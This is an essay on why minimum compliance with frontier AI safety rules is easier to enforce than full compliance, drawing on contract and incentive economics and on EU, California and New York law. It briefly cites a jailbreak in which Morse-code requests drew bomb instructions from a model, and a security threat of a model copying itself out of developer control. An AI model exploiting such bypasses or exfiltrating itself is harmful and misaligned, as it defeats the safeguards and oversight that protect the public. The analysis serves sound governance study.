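# Enforcing AI safety requirements: why minimum compliance is easier to secure than full compliance

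## What minimum and full compliance mean

Enforcing AI safety requirements means getting the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and their employees, to carry out the safety measures that laws and company policies require. Some of this is fairly easy, because a regulator can fine a company that never ran a required test, and a company can dismiss an engineer who ignored a safety rule. But these powers don't ensure that the test is a good one.

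The companies in question are frontier developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if its scores across a wide range of capability benchmarks are at most a year behind the best available. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains such models or significantly extends them. Legislators prefer a measure they can count, such as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff, give the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for California's SB 53 and 10²⁵ for the European Union's AI Act. Many of these developers publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a danger threshold.

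### Two developers, one test

Suppose a rule requires developers to test each new model for dangerous cyber capability before releasing it and to file a report on the test. Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, each have a model ready for release.

Alder spends two days running its new model, on default settings, through hacking exercises it wrote for an earlier model, and reports that it found no dangerous capability. Birch spends six weeks on its test. It brings in specialists in offensive security, who write harder exercises, give the model better tools and far more computing power, and find that it can carry out a serious attack from start to finish. Birch delays the release while it works on safeguards, then files its report. Both companies can tick the box for "test completed and report filed" on the regulator's form.

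Both companies ran a capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something dangerous. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the work of drawing out the model's best performance. Testers choose whether to use a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, what software to wrap around it (the "scaffold") and how long to let it work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that commits the company to testing with the highest system settings, a version with almost no refusals and the best scaffolds available. Even then, any single result counts under the framework as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

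The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much one of these choices, the cap on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes as it works), can affect results. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of completing hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With a cap of 50 million, it had the same chance on tasks that take about 4 hours. For the leading models, the same change raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI also ran a simulated network attack that it thinks would take a human expert some 20 hours, and no model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A test like Alder's could therefore accurately report that a model failed to finish the attack, even if the model could finish it given enough tokens.

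Old exercises are misleading for a different reason. Once a model solves nearly all the tasks in a set, its score no longer shows how much more it could do. By May 2026, AISI had found that some of the newest models had reached the limit of what its own suite of narrow cyber tasks could measure.

A low cap does not by itself prove bad faith. AISI deliberately kept its 2.5-million-token cap in that work because without it the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons or compare them. Low caps also used to do little harm. AISI reported in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, that extra budget rarely changed the results until the generation of models that appeared around November 2025. Extra budget also doesn't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, every model that AISI tried levelled off within the usual budget.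 Alder therefore has a respectable defence of how it tested.

Something like the contrast between Alder and Birch may have occurred inside a single company. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that GPT-4 had six months of testing while testers of the later o3 model had days. A second summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), reports that the newspaper had eight sources, all "familiar with the matter". They described less thorough tests and fewer resources, which is more informative than the shorter testing time. A developer that has automated its tests might need fewer days for the same work, and an outsider who knew only the number of days could not tell whether testing had become faster or less thorough.

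### The terms

Alder's conduct is minimum compliance, which means doing just enough to avoid a provable breach of a safety requirement. Birch's is full compliance, which means doing the safety work with the effort and judgement needed to serve the requirement's purpose.

Full compliance requires only as much effort as the purpose of the test calls for. Testers need that limit because AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to a model's success rate, so they can nearly always get a slightly higher score by spending exponentially more. If the purpose is to learn what attackers could do with the model, the tester should spend roughly what a plausible attacker would. That is more than Alder spent, though runs at 50 million tokens cost AISI only about $10 on average and always less than $60. The total bill is higher because a reliable estimate needs many tasks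 and many repeats. Even with this limit, two competent evaluators could disagree about whether Birch needed six weeks or four. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation, and without one, even full compliance can't guarantee that a model is safe.

A similar gap exists in other fields. *Purpose Driven Compliance* (2026), by a law professor at Duke University, argues that enforcement authorities necessarily accept imperfect compliance, but that this gives a firm no reason to adopt the lower standard for itself. On that view, a company can hold itself to full compliance even where no authority could enforce it.

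A gross violation is a breach plain enough for an outsider to detect and prove. If Alder had released its model without testing it, the regulator could have proved the breach with only the release date and the absence of test results on file. "Gross" here describes how visible the breach is, not how wrong it is. Inventing test results would be worse than skipping the test, but it might stay hidden until somebody produced the logs.

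Safety effort is the time, staff, computing power, skill and care that go into making a system safe. Some of this is easy to record. A developer can state how many tokens, hours and dollars it allowed per attempt, and AISI would like evaluators to publish such limits, though only some do now. Skill and care are much harder to record. A log may show that a specialist spent an afternoon with the model, but not whether she tried what a good attacker would have tried.

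Verifiable means provable to a third party, such as a court or regulator, and not merely known to the people involved. Economists rely on this distinction. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes a buyer and a seller who can both see what a product costs to make but can't prove it to an outsider. Alder's testers may know that their test was weak, and the regulator may suspect it. To prove it, the regulator would have to show what a better test would have found and respond to a company that can cite published reasons for a low cap.

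Hart calls what Alder did "shading", which means performing less well than one could while staying within the terms of the contract. The term does not fit perfectly. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) explains shading as the response of a party that feels short-changed, whereas a competitor's earlier launch date is enough reason for Alder to do it.

### Two levels of enforcement

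Company leaders enforcing safety rules on their staff face the same difficulty as a government enforcing them on a company.

Suppose instead that Alder's leaders want the test that Birch ran, and they order it. The engineer in charge has another project waiting, so he reuses the old exercises, makes a few half-hearted attempts at harder ones and reports that the team found nothing alarming. The leaders can dismiss him if he skipped the test, but they may be unable to tell whether he searched as well as he could have.

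Leaders have advantages over a regulator. They can read the logs, question the team, and usually move someone off a project without going to court, so they can act on much that they know but could not prove there. Hart's lecture illustrates this kind of authority with a power plant that depends on a neighbouring coal mine. The plant's owner can buy the mine, order its manager to dig coal with less ash, and replace her if she refuses. But ash content is easy to measure when the coal arrives, whereas a careful search for dangerous capabilities and a lazy one produce the same one-line result if neither finds any.

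The two levels also depend on each other. A regulator can influence the quality of a test only through the company's leaders, who can influence it only through their staff, and effort can be lost at either step. In the account of OpenAI's testing above, the people close to the work complained of too little time and too few resources, which suggests that the leaders were responsible for the shortfall. The EU's Code of Practice, which elaborates on the AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, tries to secure compliance among staff through commitments made by the company. According to Kodama and Chen, its signatories undertake to resource their risk teams appropriately and to keep risk staff independent, with incentives to estimate risk correctly. Legal protection for whistleblowers works from the staff level up, by helping an employee who knows that a test was a sham take the evidence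 to a regulator who could not have found it alone.

### Four kinds of requirement

The difference between minimum and full compliance matters more for some requirements than for others. Requirements may be prohibitions, procedures, disclosures or duties to achieve a result. As a rough rule, minimum compliance is enough when the required act itself provides the protection, but not when the act is a way of finding something out.

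**Prohibitions** are the easiest case. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If a rule forbids a company to publish them, the company complies fully by not publishing them. Other bans are less clear-cut. Signatories of the EU Code promise not to retaliate against staff who report serious risks to the authorities, and the Code counts negative evaluations and hostile work environments as retaliation. A dismissal the day after a report is much easier to recognise as retaliation than a lukewarm appraisal six months later.

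**Procedures** oblige a company to take certain steps, such as running a test, obtaining a second signature or admitting outside evaluators. When the step itself provides the protection, as when no single employee can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, carrying it out achieves most of the rule's purpose. This is less true of testing. The EU Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days with a model before release, but a company can give them all twenty with a version that refuses half their questions. The Code also calls for adequate access, staff and computing power, but someone then has to judge what is adequate. *Frontier AI Auditing* links the general problem to Goodhart's law: once a metric becomes a target for compliance, people work towards the metric and lose sight of the outcome behind it. Requiring more steps does not necessarily solve the problem.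 Hart observes that American contracts with private prisons set detailed requirements for food, hygiene and health care but still leave a contractor free to save money by hiring unqualified guards.

**Disclosures** oblige a company to tell a regulator or the public what it knows. When the company already knows a plain fact, minimum compliance achieves nearly all of what full compliance would. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury, and a prompt, accurate report serves the purpose even if the company wrote it grudgingly. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and owe fewer reports. Alder's filing to the regulator has the same flaw, because it accurately describes a test that was unlikely to find much.

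**Duties to achieve a result** leave the method to the company. The EU Code has signatories set a security goal and adopt measures adequate to meet it. The goal must at least cover outside attackers other than states and threats from insiders, including a model that copies itself out of the company's control. In principle, minimum and full compliance should be the same under such a duty, because a company that achieves the result has done what the rule was for. But an enforcer often cannot see whether the company has achieved it, since a year without a theft could be due to excellent security or to luck.

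The hardest duty in this group is to find failures that nobody has yet thought of. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that reliably gave instructions for building bombs when a user asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. No regulator would have put Morse code on a checklist. Finding such a flaw takes skill and initiative, which regulators can't create by requiring them. The document also concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. A company that runs only the tests on its list will therefore tend to miss the failures this duty is meant to catch, even though its records will look complete.

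A prohibition can have the same weakness when it depends on a test. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to a million dollars per violation. Alder's hypothetical framework forbids the release of any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a certain class of attack. AISI gives the example of a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens that might reach 30% at 50 million. Alder could test that model at 2 million tokens, record 5% and release it without violating the framework.

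## Why penalties stop violations without securing effort

A fine deters a company from breaking a rule when the company expects to pay more in fines than it saves. How much it expects to pay depends on how often the regulator can prove a violation. Proving that a company ran no test is far easier than proving that it ran a weak one, so a fine large enough to stop companies from skipping tests can still leave weak tests profitable.

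### How large a fine has to be

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats an offence as a choice like any other. A person commits it if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Suppose an offence brings a gain g, the authorities detect and prove it with probability p, and the penalty is F. The offender keeps g either way and incurs F with probability p, so the offence is worth g − pF on average. It is no longer worthwhile when pF exceeds g, or equivalently, when F exceeds g/p.

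The fine needed to deter a violation depends heavily on the probability of proving it, as two cases with invented numbers show. Suppose that skipping a required test saves a company $50 million, and that the regulator, which can't check every release, proves the omission half the time. The fine must then exceed $50 million ÷ 0.5, or $100 million. Now suppose that the company runs the test shallowly. This saves only $40 million, because the company still pays for a few days of work and a report, but the regulator can prove the test was shallow just 2% of the time. The fine must now exceed $40 million ÷ 0.02, or $2 billion, which is twenty times as much as in the first case even though the company saves less.

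The company can also choose between the two violations. If the fine for either is $10 million, skipping the test is worth $45 million on average and the shallow test $39.8 million, so the company skips. Once the fine passes about $21 million, the shallow test becomes the better choice, and it stays better than a proper test until the fine reaches $2 billion. Every fine in that enormous range has the same effect on this company. A legislature that raised the maximum from $30 million to $1 billion would change nothing about how the company tests, though the regulator would find no skipped tests and might reasonably think that the law was working. (SB 53's maximum of a million dollars per violation is too low to deter either violation in this example.)

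In theory, a larger fine F can make up for a low probability of punishment p. Becker showed that this works if offenders care only about the average outcome, and that a society could even save money on police and courts by letting p fall towards zero. He noted that English-speaking countries did something similar in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when they convicted few offenders but punished them rather severely. How well this works depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A company that dislikes risk would give up the shallow test at a lower fine, and one that likes risk would need a higher one. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States, in which the chance of conviction generally had more effect than the severity of the sentence. In his theory, this implies that the offenders liked risk. But the crimes included robbery and burglary, so the estimates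 are weak evidence of how company boards view risk.

Very large fines are also a problem because courts make mistakes. Suppose a court would wrongly fine one careful company in a hundred. The fine then deters carelessness only to the extent that a careless company is more likely to be fined than a careful one. In the example, that difference is one percentage point, so the fine has to exceed $4 billion. At that level, a company that tested properly expects to lose $40 million to wrongful penalties, exactly what it could have saved by testing badly. Many companies also could not pay such a fine.

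*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) explains why p tends to be low for AI companies. The regulator must prove non-compliance, but the provider holds most of the information. Regulators could demand the model's weights and training details, but some policymakers have argued that practical regulation must rely on black-box access, judging a model only by querying it and studying its answers. The paper also illustrates the problem of errors with a regulatory mechanism that shuts out a compliant provider because it can't distinguish that provider from non-compliant ones.

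*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) is more encouraging. It models an AI provider and the firms that pay to use its system, and finds that audits and fines raise investment in safety at no extra cost to the government, although they reduce profits and might slow adoption. But the paper assumes perfect enforcement. If p were 1 in the example above, a fine of just over $40 million would be enough to stop the shallow test, and most of the difficulty would disappear.

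A regulator that could raise p might still choose not to maximize it. Inspectors, experts and court cases cost money, and Becker's main question was how many offences a society should tolerate, given the cost of preventing them. Eliminating all shallow testing may cost more than it is worth. Tolerating some of it is harder to justify, though, if a single missed capability could cause a catastrophe.

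### How pressure on paperwork can reduce quality

In Becker's model, an offender chooses whether to break a rule. The people who run a safety test also choose how to divide their time, and a penalty can lead them to divide it less effectively.

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in contracts between a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. The work has several parts, and the principal can measure only some of them. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills on the test. Teachers may also respond to such pressure by cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 passing test answers to her geography students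 to improve her own rating.

Their model allows for many kinds of work and many ways of measuring it. A simple special case, again with invented numbers, is enough to show the effect. Let a be the amount of documented work that a safety team does, such as completed runs and filed reports, and let b be the unobserved quality of its search for dangerous capabilities. The pressure on documented work is s, so each unit of a earns the team s in credit or spares it s in penalties. Nobody outside can reward b, but the team has its own reason to do it, v, which might be professional pride or worry about what the model could do. The work costs the team

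(a² + b²)/2 + kab

where k is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If k is positive, doing more of one makes the other more costly, as happens when both take up the same people's hours.

The team chooses a and b to make sa + vb, minus this cost, as large as possible. At the best choice, a little more of either kind of work would bring the team exactly as much as it costs, which gives two equations:

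s = a + kb

v = b + ka

Solving them gives

a = (s − kv)/(1 − k²)

b = (v − ks)/(1 − k²)

When k is positive, s has a minus sign in the formula for b, so more pressure on documented work lowers quality. The table gives the results for v = 4.

| Pressure on documented work (s) | Documented work, k = 0.5 | Quality, k = 0.5 | Documented work, k = −0.5 | Quality, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 5.33 | 6.67 |
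| 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 1.33 | 10.67 | 9.33 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 13.33 | 10.67 |

With k = 0.5, raising s from 2 to 6 increases documented work from 0 to 5.33 and cuts work on quality from 4 to 1.33, even though the team's total work rises from 4 to 6.67. Anyone who saw only the team's files would conclude that the pressure had helped. At s = 8, the team does no work on quality.

In this example, each additional unit of s adds 1.33 units of documented work and removes 0.67 units of quality. The added pressure therefore does good on balance only if a unit of documented work is worth more than k units of quality, which is half a unit here. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula contains the same comparison, and in some cases it implies that the principal should discourage the measured work even though that work has some value.

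They also prove a stronger result about a contractor who renovates a home. Suppose the contractor can move effort freely between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and attention to detail, which the owner can't, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus for finishing on time, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus.

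A regulator should hesitate before copying that contract, because some companies might do no safety work unless forced to. If v is zero and k is positive, b is zero at any positive pressure, so the pressure can't reduce quality any further and at least produces some documented work. The pressure does reduce quality at companies that were already searching carefully. One rule usually has to cover both kinds of company, so a requirement that improves the worst developer's conduct may slightly worsen the best one's.

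None of this follows if k is negative, meaning each kind of work makes the other easier. With k = −0.5, raising s from 2 to 6 increases documented work from 5.33 to 10.67 and quality from 6.67 to 9.33. Requiring testers to keep full transcripts of their runs might have this effect, because they can use the transcripts to see where a model nearly succeeded and what to try next. Requiring a long form that nobody uses afterwards probably wouldn't make their other work easier.

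A randomised trial in government-run rural primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh may be a real case of a negative k. It tested teacher incentives, which Holmstrom and Milgrom used to illustrate the danger. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2009) found that when teachers earned bonuses for better test scores, students improved on conceptual questions as well as mechanical ones, and also did better in subjects that carried no bonus. The 2011 version, published under the same title, reports gains of 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language after two years, with no evidence of harmful side effects. A child who reads better will probably also do better in other subjects. We can't infer from this that better safety paperwork improves safety testing in the same way, but the trial does show that the sign of k should be tested rather than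 assumed.

Leaders can also reduce the conflict by splitting the work between groups. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with stronger incentives for the first. At Birch, one group could handle the filings while another, on a fixed salary, looked for dangerous capabilities. A regulator can encourage a company to do this, but the two groups would still share a budget, and pressure on the filings could divert money from the search.

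### What a court can compel

Even if pressure on documented work causes the trouble, Hart and Moore give a reason to doubt that a legislature could fix it by requiring quality directly. They call performance within the letter of a contract "perfunctory" and performance within its spirit "consummate", terms they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. A court can enforce only perfunctory performance. For example, a judge can establish whether a wedding caterer fed the guests, but not how good the cake was. The caterer might save on ingredients, refuse to talk through the customer's last-minute worries, or do exactly what the contract says and nothing more.

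Minimum and full compliance are the same two kinds of performance, applied to a safety requirement instead of a contract. A statute can require a "thorough" test, but the regulator would then have to prove that Alder's test wasn't thorough, which is as hard as before.

Courts judge quality in some professions. In a medical negligence case, a judge or jury can compare what a doctor did with what competent colleagues would have done. Such a standard lets a court enforce part of consummate performance. AI testing has few settled standards so far, and even a good one would leave a company free to do no more than it requires.

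Paying for quality afterwards can also fail to secure effort. Hart and Moore consider a buyer who holds back part of the price as a bonus for good work. Once the work is done, the buyer gains by claiming that it was poor and keeping the money. Custom may prevent this, as it does with tips, but then a seller who expects a 15% to 20% tip whatever she does has little reason to try harder. If a regulator could grant or refuse a reward at its own discretion, companies might likewise come to fear arbitrary refusals or to treat approval as routine.

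Disclosure laws instead make a company publish information and let others react to it. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure restrains companies only when combined with enforcement and performance standards that turn the information into limits on what a company may do. It scores SB 53 two out of five for accountability, which it says the law addresses only through whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A performance standard would bring back the question of who can prove that a company fell short of it.

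Hart and Moore's theory needs some adjustment to fit AI companies. They assume that consummate performance costs about the same as perfunctory performance, so a party who feels fairly treated is happy to provide it. In the invented example, a proper test cost $40 million more than a shallow one, and no company is likely to spend that out of goodwill towards its regulator. Hart and Moore also expect parties to accept their contract's terms as fair because they agreed on them in a reasonably competitive market. A company doesn't negotiate a statute like a contract, and may have lobbied against it.

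Hart and Moore admitted that their psychological assumptions were strong and hoped that experiments would test them. A later experiment confirmed the trade-off they had predicted between rigid and flexible contracts. But the difficulty for courts exists whenever a judge can't tell good work from bad, whatever the company's reason for choosing the bad work.

### Where the argument weakens

Outsiders can sometimes see quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that commercial building contracts often include bonuses or penalties for finishing on time, while home renovation contracts rarely do. They attribute this to commercial construction being more standardised, which lets buyers specify and monitor quality. Factories that pay by the piece often check the pieces carefully. If inspectors could rerun a sample of a company's safety tests with a larger budget, and so prove shallow testing 40% of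 the time instead of 2%, the fine needed to deter it in the example would fall from $2 billion to $100 million, and raising the chance of proof that much is likely to achieve more than any increase in the fine.

A regulator could also put the burden of proof on the company. *The case for mandatory pre deployment safety audits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that developers present a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy, and wait until an audit clears it. Weak evidence would delay the release without anyone having to prove a violation, which would give the company a reason to produce better evidence. But the auditor would still have to judge the quality of that evidence. The company benefits from whatever evidence convinces the auditor to clear the release, and a search that finds a dangerous capability is unlikely to do that.

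A regulator hardly needs to measure effort when an outsider can verify the result. If it hires skilled attackers to try to steal a model's weights, it doesn't need to know how many hours the security team worked. But it is hard to keep rules focused only on results. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that such rules seem absolute but soften greatly once the regulator issues guidance on how companies should act, and that companies then mainly have to design and run suitable governance systems. Much of that governance work is, again, documented work.

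Making a company pay for the harm it causes is a more promising way to raise quality, because it gives the company its own reason to care about b. In the model with k = 0.5 and s = 6, raising v from 4 to 6 brings quality back from 1.33 to 4, while documented work falls only from 5.33 to 4. Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion about workers who own the assets they use. A fast-food franchisee, who owns the restaurant's future value, typically keeps at least 90% of sales revenue, while the manager of a company-owned branch usually gets no explicit bonus. The company can give the franchisee a strong incentive to sell because she would lose money if she let the restaurant decay. But this arrangement works best when the agent isn't very averse to risk and the asset's value doesn't vary much. Catastrophic harm from AI is close to the opposite case, because it is rare and could exceed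 the company's total assets.

Some staff and some companies don't need an outside reason to work hard on safety. A researcher who thinks the model may be dangerous has a high v and will search hard in any spare time she has. *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, another LessWrong post, describes a developer who is asked to spend significant time on safety tests he considers excessive, and suggests that he will rush through them. The post treats "researcher pain" as a key indicator of test quality. Its statement that companies choose whether to test is out of date now that California and the EU regulate frontier developers, but a legal duty doesn't make the developer any keener to test.

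A company's own motives also vary with the topic. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness affect which safety research companies have reason to do. Customers will want AI agents that cooperate well, so research on interactions between agents has some commercial use. But if several developers' systems cause a failure together, it may be unclear who is to blame, which weakens the concern for reputation and makes effective rules harder to write. The same company could therefore have a high v for preventing embarrassing failures in its own product and a low v for problems it shares with its rivals.

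### Research that nobody can specify in advance

Safety research may be the hardest kind of effort to secure through penalties, because a rule can require a test for a named capability but can't require a discovery. It also tends to have the features that *Agency Costs and Innovation* (Holmström, 1988) attributes to innovation projects, which are risky, unpredictable, long, labour-intensive and hard to compare with other projects. Someone who spends a year trying to detect whether models conceal their intentions may find nothing, and without a similar project for comparison, her leaders can't tell whether she worked badly or chose a hard question.

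Holmström's model quantifies the difficulty. A project's payoff depends on the agent's effort and on luck, and the employer can give the agent a share of it. The best share is 1/(1 + rcσ²), where r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, c how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² how much luck varies. If rc = 1, the agent should get half the payoff when σ² is 1, but only a tenth when σ² is 9. When the outcome is very uncertain, a strong incentive mostly rewards or punishes luck, so the employer has to tolerate failure. Holmström's remedy is to monitor the work itself more closely to make up for the weaker reward for results.

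But a laboratory must choose what to monitor, and a researcher who must hit documented milestones will favour questions that produce them. Holmström also argues that large firms develop rigid rules to control routine work, and that these rules restrict experiments and screen out inventive people. A laboratory that disciplined its safety researchers for missed milestones might lose those with the highest v, who least needed discipline.

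Societies have found ways to encourage discoveries without describing them first. Tirole (1999) considers why they don't have a judge assess an invention's value to society and pay the inventor accordingly. The judge might be incompetent, have little reason to become informed, or collude with one side to misstate the value. A patent largely avoids the need to describe the invention's value before or after it is made, although somebody still has to define how much the patent covers. The inventor then earns whatever the market will pay, so a patent does little to encourage a safety method that no customer wants to buy.

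*Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) challenges the idea that contracts can't govern open-ended work. It describes how companies that innovate together combine a formal contract with informal cooperation. Each partner invests in learning what the other can do and would lose that investment by switching to someone else, which deters cheating that a written contract could not. An AI company and an outside research group might well work together on these terms. It is less clear that an AI company and a regulator could, because the company can't switch to another regulator, so the threat of losing the relationship is not there to deter cheating.

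Safety research is probably the hardest case for penalties, because nobody can define the violation. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a promise to spend a certain sum on research, but not for failing to have a good idea. Rewards are easier to apply, because a researcher who finds something can often prove it. Once somebody had discovered that a model gave bomb-making instructions in response to Morse code, anyone with access could check by sending the same request. A tester who looks carefully and finds nothing has no such proof of her work.

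## Writing requirements that can be enforced

The wording of a requirement partly determines what a regulator can later prove. A drafter who wants frontier developers to test their models for dangerous cyber capability can specify the test, specify the result, require each company to write and follow a plan, or require reasonable care. Each option changes what the regulator must prove and how a company like Alder could do only the minimum.

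### Four ways to write the rule

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. A technology-based rule, also called prescriptive, specifies what the firm must do. A performance-based rule requires the firm to achieve a result, an idea that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces to the Code of Hammurabi. A management-based rule requires the firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to control them. A general duty of reasonable care applies at every stage and specifies nothing. The table applies each to the cyber test.

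| Type of rule | Possible wording | What an enforcer can prove | What Alder can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Run these 200 exercises with 50 million tokens per attempt | That the logs show fewer exercises or a lower cap | Run the list and look no further |
| Performance standard | Release no model that enables an attack causing $1 billion in damage | A breach, once an attack has happened and someone has traced it to the model | Release the model and hope |
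| Management-based | Write a plan for testing cyber risk, publish it and follow it | That there is no plan, or that the company departed from its clear words | Write an undemanding plan |
| Reasonable care | Take reasonable care to prevent serious attacks using the model | That competent developers would have done more | Copy the industry's usual practice, even if it is weak |

The prescriptive rule is the easiest to enforce, and this one would have caught Alder's low token cap. Such rules suit industries where firms work in similar ways and the technology is stable, so they fit frontier AI poorly. Early in 2025, when extra tokens still made little difference to cyber test results, a drafter could reasonably have written into law a cap of 2.5 million tokens, which would have been out of date within months.

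Performance standards work when the government can measure the result cheaply, as it can with many factory emissions. Coglianese and Lazer point out that such standards fail for chemical accidents, because no laboratory test shows whether a plant handles its chemicals safely and accidents are rare. AI catastrophes pose the same problem. A regulator could instead limit something measurable, such as a model's success rate in a simulated attack, but it would then have to specify how to run the simulation, which is again prescription.

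Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules, which leave decisions to the people who know most about the risks, when results are hard to measure and firms differ or change quickly. Frontier AI meets both conditions. But Coglianese and Lazer add that the approach works only if the regulator can tell whether firms plan properly and then carry out their plans.

A duty of reasonable care has few loopholes because it has little wording to exploit, but it is unclear what the duty requires. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article on why technology laws miss their aims, borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is much easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", although some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. Broad duties can still work. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law,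 makes contracts in restraint of trade illegal, and courts have had since 1890 to work out what that means.

### Making firms write plans

Food safety regulation has a well-developed example of a management-based rule. American meat processors must identify the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what they did when something went wrong. Each company chooses its own limits. If its plan gives a minimum cooking temperature, an inspector can compare that figure with the temperatures in the log.

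In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm decides whether to pay for planning before it knows what carrying out the plan would gain or cost it. Suppose planning costs $5 million. A firm that expects to gain $8 million from the plan will write one without being told to. A firm that expects to gain only $3 million won't, even if the plan would turn out to be profitable, so a rule that merely requires planning may be enough to get it to act. Massachusetts requires large users of toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce their use but doesn't require them to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified.

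The plan might instead show that the necessary safeguards would cost the firm $20 million more than they bring in. The firm will then carry out the plan only if it expects the penalties for not doing so to exceed $20 million. Coglianese and Lazer think the most common case is a firm with too little reason either to plan or to carry out a costly plan, so the regulator has to enforce both planning and implementation.

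Enforcing only the second step can make matters worse. If the law binds a firm to whatever plan it writes, the firm has a reason to plan less, or to hide what it learned. Suppose Alder's staff, while drafting its safety framework, work out that isolating its most capable models during tests would cost $20 million a year. Alder has to isolate them only if the framework includes this measure, and if staff leave it out, the regulator may never learn that they considered it. A duty to follow a framework therefore needs to come with a duty to show the regulator the analysis behind it.

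The evidence that planning rules reduce harm is encouraging but limited. The Massachusetts survey counted projects that firms said they had carried out, but didn't measure pollution. Coglianese and Nash (2006) noted relatively few empirical studies and little effort to draw them together. A year later Lori Bennear, in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared manufacturing plants across American states and found that toxic releases fell more at plants subject to planning laws. Those firms could measure what they released. Food regulators likewise back up their planning rules with tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Regulators have no equally dependable way to measure dangerous AI capabilities, so we should expect planning rules to work less well in AI.

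### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act begins with broad duties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Words such as "adequate" set a standard much like reasonable care. The Code of Practice adds a management-based requirement that signatories write and apply a safety framework. It also includes a few prescriptive details, such as the twenty business days recommended for evaluators. A regulator could easily show that a signatory had no framework, but would need expert evidence to show that its mitigations were inadequate. A developer may also decline to sign the Code and show that it complies with the Act in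 some other way.

California's SB 53 relies more on the company's own plan. Large developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) summarises these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also forbids misleading statements about compliance. It lists topics the framework must cover, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but lets the developer choose the thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days.

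New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The act gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally gives 15 days. Under either law, an enforcer can readily prove that a framework is missing or a report was late, but can prove that a company broke its framework only if the framework is clear.

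### Promises that a company writes for itself

A company that must keep its own commitments has a reason to make them vague. Alder could promise to "allow at least 50 million tokens per attempt" or to "use appropriate elicitation methods". Its engineers might prefer the first because it tells them what to do, but its lawyers will prefer the second because it would be hard to show that Alder broke it. If Birch makes ten precise commitments and Alder makes none, Birch runs the greater legal risk even if it does far more testing.

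Legislators can reduce this incentive by listing the questions a company must answer and letting it decide the answers. Massachusetts requires only that firms comprehensively evaluate "appropriate technologies, procedures and training programs". The federal rule on chemical accidents, by contrast, lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, including normal operations, emergency shutdown and equipment inspections. It doesn't specify how to shut the plant down, but an inspector can see at once if the shutdown procedure is missing. An AI law could similarly require a framework to state the token budget for each test and the reason for choosing it. A framework that promised only "appropriate elicitation methods" would then violate the law.

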